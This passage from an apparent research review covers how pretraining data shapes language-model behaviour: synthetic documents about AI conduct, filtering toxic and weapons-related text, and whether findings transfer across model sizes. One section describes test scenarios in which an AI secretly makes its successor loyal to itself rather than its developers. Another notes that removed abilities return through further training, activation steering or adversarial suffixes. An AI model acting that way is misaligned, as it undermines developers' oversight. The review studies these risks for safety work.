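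Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers tune the comparison. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that they usually fix the training recipe for natural text, then vary the length of the artificial phase until the final loss is lowest. This allows several attempts at training with artificial data but only one at training the ordinary model. A fairer test would tune the ordinary recipe as many times.

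The choice of natural language may also matter. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) trained models on bracket languages before natural languages including Albanian, Czech and Finnish, and found that this doesn't always help.

In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained first on formal logical derivations still showed a distinctive difference between their layers after 100 billion tokens of natural text. Such a difference can persist without making a model better, so only tests of performance can show whether the early training had a lasting benefit.

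*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* objects to putting all the synthetic data first, not to using synthetic data in general. Mixing it into natural text might prevent forgetting. The experiment in which 3 per cent synthetic text made SmolLM2 compose answers instead of copying them is encouraging, though it lasted for only a billion tokens.

### Documents about how an AI should act

Newly written documents can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI systems influence what a model does when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They hypothesised that a model learns from such text how an AI is expected to act. They did not first trace any behaviour to pretraining documents.

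The researchers used 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own, and the second choice counts as misaligned. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, podcasts and similar sources, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including news reports, research papers and science fiction. In one set of documents, the AI acts well and explains why it rejected the alternative. In the other set, it acts badly. The researchers had no documents written for the other 1,503 questions, which they based on textbooks.

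They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, adding synthetic text that made up about 1 per cent of the data. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

| Synthetic documents | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI acts badly | 51% | 40% |
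| AI acts well | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents cover the same situations in similar quantities, so the large drop in the last row must come from what the AI does in those situations, not from the amount of text about AI. The drop was about as large on the questions without matching documents, so the model had not just memorised answers.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent. The model without synthetic documents chose the aligned action only slightly more often than that, and the model with bad examples chose it no more often than chance on the first set of questions. On the second set, the bad examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, and their error bars measure variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

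The model may also have learned to pick the option that sounds like the AI in the documents. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the questions, and one option in each describes responsible conduct. A model could therefore do well without behaving like that AI in a longer task where nobody spells out the choice. Tests in which the model has to act would help distinguish these explanations.

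The effect persisted after the models had the same later training on conversations and preferred answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model without synthetic documents. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

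Adding the documents only in the last 10 per cent of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. In pre-pretraining, by contrast, the constructed text comes first, and the model can forget it during all the natural-language training that follows. The effect of the bad examples did not last in the same way. After the later training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has learned it clearly early on.

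## Removing documents to weaken an ability

Developers sometimes want a model to lack an ability, such as writing abuse or explaining how to make a weapon. Training a pretrained model to refuse leaves the ability in place, and users can often bring it out with an unusual prompt or a little further training. Leaving the relevant text out of pretraining might stop the model from acquiring the ability. The removal has to weaken that ability without doing much harm to others, and the ability has to stay weak when people try to restore it.

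### Deleting toxic documents

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried this with toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to score every document by its estimated influence on the model's average loss on toxic completions from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts with continuations. They deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

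To measure toxicity, they generated 25 short continuations of each test prompt, used a classifier to rate each continuation from 0 to 1, and averaged each prompt's highest rating over all prompts. They also measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss $L$ and rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

Deleting up to 10 per cent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33 per cent, but raised perplexity by 21 per cent and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13 per cent. Some of that damage may come from training on half as much text.

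Many of the highest-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words such as "the". A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so many small scores can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose five tokens in a 1,000-token forum page are insults that score 1 each, and the other 995 score −0.01 each. The total is −4.95, so the page seems to make the model less toxic and stays in the corpus. A news story with 1,000 harmless tokens that score 0.01 each has a total of 10, so it is removed, and the model loses 1,000 tokens of ordinary English that contained no insults.

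### From documents to tokens

Coalson and colleagues changed the method in five ways:

1. They subtracted the average gradient of the loss on non-toxic completions, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$, from the average on toxic ones, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$. This is the same kind of contrast that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar, and it removes most of the influence of words like "the".
2. They scored each token separately, so that the five insults stand out from the rest of the page. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is
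$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij})$$
3. They ranked documents by how densely they contain high-scoring tokens, because an isolated high score is often an error. Only the top 1 per cent of tokens counted. For each document, they rescaled the number of such tokens, $s$, and the sum of their scores, $f$, to lie between 0 and 1, and took the harmonic mean $2sf/(s+f)$. A page with one extreme outlier might have $s = 0.01$ and $f = 0.5$, which gives 0.02. A page with 0.3 for both gets 0.3.
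4. They worked down this ranking and selected each high-scoring token together with the token on either side, since an insult usually spans several tokens. They stopped at 20 million tokens, or 2 per cent of the corpus.
5. They left the selected tokens $T$ in the text but penalised the model for predicting them:
$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

Training ignores the selected tokens when $\lambda = 0$ and pushes the model away from predicting them when $\lambda = 1$, the chosen value.

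The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a filter that used a toxicity classifier to find toxic documents and replaced them with clean ones.

| Model | Toxicity, ordinary training | Toxicity, documents filtered | Toxicity, IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
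| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.127 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. It also reduced subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, by a factor of more than two, as measured by a different classifier. The best competing method came close, with scores from 0.118 to 0.162, but it needs a second model to steer every word the first one generates.

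The harm to fluency grew with model size. Perplexity rose by 4 per cent in the smallest model and by 29 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B, which became worse at predicting web text than an ordinary Pythia-410M. Coalson and colleagues blame the small corpus and expect the method to work well with more data, but they haven't tested this. The penalty did much less harm when applied during further training of finished models. Toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent.

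The change from documents to tokens explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. Ignoring the selected 2 per cent of tokens during training roughly halved Pythia-410M's toxicity score, to 0.30, with no rise in perplexity. Deleting half the documents had cut toxicity by only a third in the smaller model. The penalty then lowered Pythia-410M's score from 0.30 to 0.14. The change to tokens can't fully explain even the drop to 0.30, because the selection also relied on the subtraction, the ranking and the neighbouring tokens.

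IF-Guide is sensitive to its settings. Pythia-410M scored 0.44 for toxicity when Coalson and colleagues left out the neighbouring tokens and 0.48 when they included two on each side. With $\lambda$ above 1, training broke down and toxicity exceeded 0.80. They tuned these settings but used published settings for the main competing methods, which may have favoured IF-Guide.

They also conclude that influence functions identify harmful text better than standard classifiers, because ignoring the tokens that influence functions selected worked better than removing the documents that a classifier selected. But some of that advantage may come from selecting tokens instead of whole documents, not from using influence functions to select them.

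### Filters that use classifiers

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering documents with filtering individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using classifiers for both. They removed medical text from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to preserve related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

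Their token classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. They treated the medical tokens in two ways, masking and removal. Masking leaves the tokens in the text but ignores the loss on them, as IF-Guide does with $\lambda = 0$. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens weakened ability in biology less than filtering documents did, when both weakened ability in medicine by the same amount. About 77 per cent of documents contained medical tokens, so a document filter has to either leave many medical passages in place or remove much of the corpus. The document classifier selected 18 per cent of documents, and about half of the tokens in these were not medical.

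Filtering became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/30 of the compute if whole documents were filtered, and less than 1/7,000 if tokens were removed. The second figure appears to be an extrapolation, because their smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as their largest, assuming compute grows with the square of model size.

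The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no effect on other subjects. A model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism.

To address real dangers, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out whole documents on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. They note that earlier safeguards rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of training designed to undo them. According to Rathi and Radford, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on text filtered with a blocklist was ten times as resistant to such training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

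In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33 per cent relative to the random baseline, while beneficial abilities survived. Raw accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, according to a summary of the study. If guessing would give 25 per cent, the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. The summary also reports no loss on general knowledge, code or prose.

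It is hard to tell how widely developers use such filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

### How a removed ability can return

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it on the missing text. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their filtered models needed to match an unfiltered one, and compared them with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activations on unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, while token masking raised this to 3 times and token removal to 13 times. Filtering therefore increases the amount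 of text needed to restore an ability, but does not prevent someone from restoring it. The gap between masking and removal suggests that a model learns something useful from text in its input, even when it isn't trained to predict that text.

IF-Guide's penalty may also teach a model to recognise toxic contexts and avoid toxic replies, rather than prevent it from learning about toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found that the penalised Pythia-1B gave toxic words almost no probability at any layer. But when they shifted its activations away from the direction associated with toxic prompts, its toxicity rose to the maximum of 1.0. The penalty did offer some protection against hostile prompts. Automatically generated suffixes made the penalised Pythia-410M produce toxic text in 22 per cent of cases, compared with about 40 per cent for the ordinary model.

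An ability is harder to remove when its support is spread across many kinds of text, because the filter has to find nearly all of it. Suppose 10 million tokens support an ability. A filter that misses 1 per cent of them leaves 100,000, and one that misses 5 per cent leaves 500,000. Similarly, when Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, the first few weakened the filter more than later ones did.

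A model can learn an ability from the small amount of relevant text that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. They also warn that models much larger than theirs might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses.

A classifier can at least recognise medical text by its vocabulary. In the traces, program code and pages of equations supported mathematical reasoning, so removing them would probably damage programming and mathematics too. The text that helped social reasoning was so varied that it is unclear what a filter should look for.

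A stricter filter catches more of the unwanted text but also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could partly make up for this loss, but stricter filtering still made their models worse overall. Filtering also has to start early, because it was about ten times less effective when they waited until 40 per cent of the way through training.

Even perfect filtering can't stop someone from putting dangerous information in the prompt. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use such information when it was provided in context, for example through a search tool. This would be expected if filtering removes facts but leaves in-context learning intact. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model that must reason at length about an unfamiliar subject gives monitoring systems more to detect.

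### Damage to neighbouring abilities

Which abilities suffer depends partly on how the developer defines the topic to remove. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or childcare. Their filter therefore removed knowledge that many biologists need, and the small loss they measured in biology doesn't include most of it. In a post about a different way to control access to dual-use abilities, Anthropic cautions that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly.

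Filtering documents can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions. The model trained on data with only the medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. They suggest that this model only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

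Small models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one but not the other. Toxicity may be an even harder case, because toxic text mostly consists of words that the model also sees in harmless contexts. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

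### Choosing between classifiers and influence scores

A classifier finds text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential tokens could pass their filter because they contain no medical knowledge, and they suggest filtering by influence as a next step. IF-Guide does this for toxicity, but it takes more compute. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Using Pythia-160M as a proxy cut this to 7.5 hours, with little difference in the results.

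Matlin and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether IF-Guide would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, once the comparison includes the compute for the influence scores. They also warn that a map of influential data could help someone corrupt a corpus or concentrate harmful skills in a model.

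## Whether a finding from one training run holds for the next

An influence score describes a past training run, but a developer has to choose data for the next one. That run may use a larger model, a different corpus or a different schedule, and the developer will probably fine-tune the model before anyone uses it. Any of these changes can prevent a finding from carrying over. Even within a single run, documents that built an ability early on may be useless later.

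### What a document is worth later on

Matlin and colleagues define the value of a change to the data as conditional on the state of training:

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

This is the effect of change $a$ on the target measure $f$ when the model has parameters $\theta_t$, the rest of its training text has mixture $w$, and an amount $B_t$ of training remains.

Suppose a developer wants a model to translate German sentences and considers adding German stories printed beside their English translations. The losses in this table are invented:

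| Model when the stories arrive | Rest of the mixture | Training left | Final loss without stories | Final loss with stories | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows few German words | No glossaries | Long | 3.00 | 2.99 | 0.01 |
| Knows few German words | Many glossaries | Long | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Knows few German words | Many glossaries | 100 steps | 3.40 | 3.39 | 0.01 |
| Translates well | Many glossaries | Long | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

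The stories help only if the training data includes text that explains the vocabulary and the model trains long enough to learn it. The first three rows start from the same checkpoint, so gradient similarity would give the stories the same score in all three. It measures only their immediate effect, without including the effect of glossaries that come later in training.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, looked for such prerequisites experimentally. They count one skill as a prerequisite of another if a model trained on an equal mixture of text for the two skills needs no more text in total to learn the second skill than a model trained only on text for the second.

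One test used puzzles in which each variable is equal to another variable or its opposite, such as r = 1, y = not r, b = not y. Finding the third value takes more reasoning steps than finding the first. A model with 125 million parameters reached a given loss on the third value in 35.9 per cent fewer training steps when it trained equally on all three values than when it trained only on the third. It therefore needed only about a fifth as many examples of the third value. In another test, a model trained to write questions in Spanish had a 4.1 per cent lower loss on that task when three-quarters of its examples involved writing questions in English or answering questions in either language than when all of them involved writing questions in Spanish.

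The order isn't always what people would expect. Models learned to predict the last digit of a sum in 32 per cent fewer steps when they were also trained to predict the tens digit, even though the last digit doesn't depend on it.

Chen and colleagues used these links to change the mixture during training. If $A_{ij}$ is how much skill $i$ helps skill $j$, and $L_j$ is the current loss on skill $j$, the share of text for skill $i$ changes as follows, before rescaling so that the shares add up to 1:

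$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_j A_{ij}L_j\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ controls how fast the shares change. Text gains weight if it helps with skills where the loss is still high, and loses its advantage once the model has learned them. On the puzzles, this method was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives halfway through training.

Prerequisites are hard to identify from labels, because grouping data by label can produce too many links or too few to suggest a useful training order. Chen and colleagues found 97.4 per cent of the possible links between groups when they grouped a set of instructions by type, which means almost every group helped every other. They found only 3.9 per cent when they grouped legal texts by source.

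These experiments continued the training of finished models, and most used small artificial or task-specific datasets. In the largest, a 3-billion-parameter model did better after 1 billion tokens of the chosen mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from seven sources. But that mixture stayed fixed throughout training, so the result doesn't show that the order of the data matters in ordinary web text.

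### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every candidate corpus, so they usually train small proxy models and assume that the best corpus for these will also be best for the large model.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this assumption with ten training sets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific articles and text chosen by DsDm. The largest model had 760 million parameters and trained on about 15 billion tokens. Its losses on six test sets correlated strongly with those of a model trained with 175 times less compute. The main text lists this smaller model at 57 million parameters, but an appendix lists it at 80 million, with 85 times less compute than the largest. For a model trained with 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weaker on two question-answering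 sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

Some small models predicted the ranking well even though their accuracy was no better than guessing. Their losses still varied with the training data in much the same way as the large model's. This suggests that such models can be useful for comparing corpora, but it doesn't show that influence scores computed from one would identify the documents that contribute to an ability it lacks.

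The ten training sets were also very different. One consisted of Markdown files and another of the text that DsDm rated most harmful. Both would probably be poor training data for everyday reasoning in models of almost any size, but developers usually have to choose between corpora that are much more alike.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies of different sizes to select text for the 760-million-parameter model. The benefit began to fall once the proxy's training compute was down to about a quarter of the large model's, but even the smallest proxy, with 125 million parameters, chose text that was much better than random. They compared influence scores directly across sizes only for image classifiers. On the ImageNet image collection, influence scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest network achieved a linear datamodeling score of at least 0.19 for that network,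 compared with 0.21 for its own influence scores. The small networks' scores were almost as good, but neither set predicted the results of retraining well.

In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues compared 25 corpora, a harder test because several were the same web text filtered differently. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether results from small models predicted which corpus would give the 1-billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks. Results from 150-million-parameter models predicted this correctly for about 80 per cent of pairs, using about 2 per cent of the large model's compute. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes was no more accurate for the same compute.

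If a developer makes four independent decisions with 80 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting them all right is $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent. Close pairs are probably harder than average, because even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy varied between runs on the same corpus with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

How reliably small models predicted the ranking of corpora also depended on the ability tested. Very small models could predict the ranking on easy school science questions, but SocialIQA, a benchmark of everyday social reasoning, was hard to predict at every size. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on two programming benchmarks was of little use for predicting the better corpus, but the probability those models gave to the right answer predicted it about 80 per cent of the time. Using probability didn't work for two mathematics benchmarks.

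### When the training settings decide the winner

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that such comparisons use the same training settings for every corpus, whereas in practice developers tune the settings to the corpus they have chosen. In one experiment, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a web corpus than on a version with duplicates removed more strictly, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

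A single training step shows why this can happen. If $g$ is the gradient on a corpus, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H_f$ the curvature of the target measure, the change in loss is approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla f^\top g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top H_f\,g$$

Suppose $\nabla f^\top g$ is 3 for corpus A and 2 for corpus B, while $g^\top H_f\,g$ is 20 for A and 4 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.029 and a step on B by 0.020. At 0.2, a step on A lowers it by 0.20 and a step on B by 0.32. At a very low learning rate, the change in loss depends mainly on $\nabla f^\top g$, the dot product used in gradient similarity.

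Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 corpora, tuning the large models separately for each corpus. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

| Study | Small models | Large model | Agreement on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 37 million parameters, 0.84 billion tokens | 760 million parameters, about 15 billion tokens | High on four of six test sets |
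| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About 80% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70 to 125 million parameters, about 20 tokens per parameter | GPT2-Large, tuned for each corpus | Rank correlation below 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, low learning rate | The same | The same | Rank correlation above 0.92 |

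These results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 means the small models pick the better corpus in about 78 per cent of pairs. That is close to the figure from DataDecide, although one study measured loss and the other accuracy. With the lower learning rate, the correlation of 0.92 means they pick correctly in about 88 per cent of pairs, which would prevent nearly half of the mistakes.

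Comparing training texts with a model that learns very slowly may work less well for abilities that appear suddenly. Such a model might never form induction heads, and then its loss would be a poor guide to which text is best for forming them. Wang and colleagues tested overall loss and general benchmarks, using models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on each text only once.

### When larger models need different text

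A lower learning rate can't help if the best data really differs between small and large models. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) reports such a case in fine-tuning. Two larger models wrote solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers chose either the solution that was most likely under the student, the model to be trained, or the one that was least likely. The table shows how much better the students did with the most likely solutions, averaged over the study's ten tests.

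| Student's parameters | Lead of likely solutions, one pass through the data | Lead of likely solutions, five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 3 billion | 10.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 4 billion | 9.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 7 billion | 7.6 points | −1.0 points |
| 8 billion | 4.0 points | −1.5 points |

After five passes, the largest student did better with the unlikely solutions on nine of the ten tests. A developer who tested only the smallest student, or stopped after one pass, would have chosen the likely solutions for the largest student too. Small students trained on unlikely solutions often repeated the question or got stuck in a loop.

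The size of the reversal is uncertain. The leads are only about one point, each result is the best of several checkpoints, and some of the tests are short. The student models also came from different generations of the Qwen family, and one was specialised in mathematics, so model size wasn't the only difference between them. The early advantage of likely solutions is much clearer.

This is consistent with the finding that results from small and large models mostly agree for whole pretraining corpora. A corpus contains both easy and hard text, so changes at each end may partly cancel out in the average. A rule that selects text by difficulty takes more from one end, so its effect is more likely to depend on model size and training length. By contrast, the repetitive text based on a trace of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model also helped the 160-million-parameter model, perhaps because both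 were still learning to copy.

### Moving a rule to another corpus

A rule can also depend on what happened to be in the corpus where it was found. Suppose pages with numbered steps score highly for arithmetic in one corpus because 80 per cent of them are worked solutions. If 80 per cent of such pages in another corpus are recipes, a rule that selects numbered steps would work in the first corpus and fail in the second, even though the original influence scores were accurate.

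Hardly any studies have tested whether a finding from one training run holds for another. The token selections in IF-Guide worked for models of several sizes, but Matlin and colleagues point out that all of these models trained on the same slice of web text with the same tokens marked. We therefore don't know whether the property behind those selections would identify toxic text in other data. The Pythia models in the induction-head experiments also shared a corpus. In the study of social reasoning, which categories were useful changed when the researchers repeated the analysis on models trained on other corpora.

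Khaddaj and colleagues applied DsDm to a different corpus from the original one, and training on the selected text again gave better results on SQuAD and LAMBADA than training on random text. But they computed new influence scores for the new corpus. Their result shows that the method works in more than one corpus, but not that a rule learned from the first set of scores would have worked in the second.

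According to Matlin and colleagues, there is still no evidence that a criterion learned from one training run improves the next. DataDecide's released corpora and models would make the experiment they propose easier, because a researcher could train only the new models and compare them with the released ones.

### Training that comes after

Developers increasingly add a mid-training stage before fine-tuning, in which they mix specialised text such as code or mathematics into the general corpus. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) studied this stage with Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 128 billion tokens.

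The benefits were specific to the subject. In the largest model, switching to a mixture with 20 per cent code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888 after fine-tuning. A mixture with 12 per cent mathematics did not change the loss on Python but lowered the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding instructions for a wide range of tasks had almost no effect on either loss.

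Liu and colleagues also found that mixing in a fairly small share of specialised text for longer worked better than switching late to specialised text alone. For code, they compared a model trained on 20 per cent code after its first 12.6 billion tokens with one trained only on code after 83 billion. The first did better with about half as many tokens of code. It also started on code much earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of keeping general text in the mixture. In further experiments that varied both the starting point and the share of code, a high share worked well early in training. A late start required a lower share, and even that couldn't make up for the delay.

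But documents about well-behaved AIs still had most of their effect when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 10 per cent of training. The best time to add text may depend on what it teaches. Learning to program may require larger changes to the model than learning which of two described actions to choose.

Reinforcement learning can change the value of pretraining text again. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The model can learn little from a problem it never solves. If it solves a type of problem once in a million attempts, 64,000 attempts will average 0.06 successes. If different pretraining text raises that rate to one in a thousand, the same number of attempts will average 64 successes. Before reinforcement learning, both models would score close to zero on an ordinary test, so a developer might wrongly conclude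 that the text made no difference.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found this kind of threshold in artificial tasks with three small models. Some models could reliably carry out every step of a solution but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning work. Tracing each step separately would miss the value of those examples.

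The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on how much of the pretraining data is hard. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports large gains when 20 to 50 per cent of the data was hard, and limited gains when none or all of it was. When models had seen almost no examples of a rare kind of context, their rewards didn't improve at all. These percentages come from controlled experiments, so they can't be assumed to hold for web text.

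Other experiments suggest that advantages from pretraining can last. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and checked the results with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. In the mathematics test, checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and ended at a higher level. This result supports more pretraining in general but doesn't show which documents were responsible.

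*Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on different mixtures of documents, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. It reports that reinforcement learning amplified patterns from pretraining, with smaller models moving towards answers that looked like code and larger ones towards ordinary language. Tracing a small model's code-like answers to pretraining documents could therefore identify text that matters much less to a larger model after the same reinforcement learning.

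### Checks before a large run

A developer can test a rule in roughly this order, starting with the checks that take the least compute:

1. **Test the text where the model will use it.** Run a continued-pretraining test from the checkpoint at which the new text would arrive, using the planned mixture. If the text helps only at an earlier checkpoint, move it earlier or drop the rule.
2. **Change the training settings.** Train small models on the competing corpora at the usual learning rate and at a much lower one, with several seeds for each. If the winner changes with the learning rate, tune the settings separately for each corpus before choosing.
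3. **Increase the size and the length of training.** Repeat the comparison with at least one larger model and several amounts of training. A lead that shrinks steadily may become a deficit in the full run, as it did with the likely mathematics solutions.
4. **Use a different corpus.** Apply the rule without computing new influence scores or adjusting its cut-off. Compare it with simpler filters at equal total compute.
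5. **Finish the training.** Give the resulting models the same mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Then test the target ability in formats that played no part in the trace, along with neighbouring abilities and safety.
6. **Try the change on part of the large run.** Branch from a saved checkpoint and train one copy with the new text and one without. Matlin and colleagues suggest a limited trial near the end of training, which saves compute but can't test text that has to arrive early.
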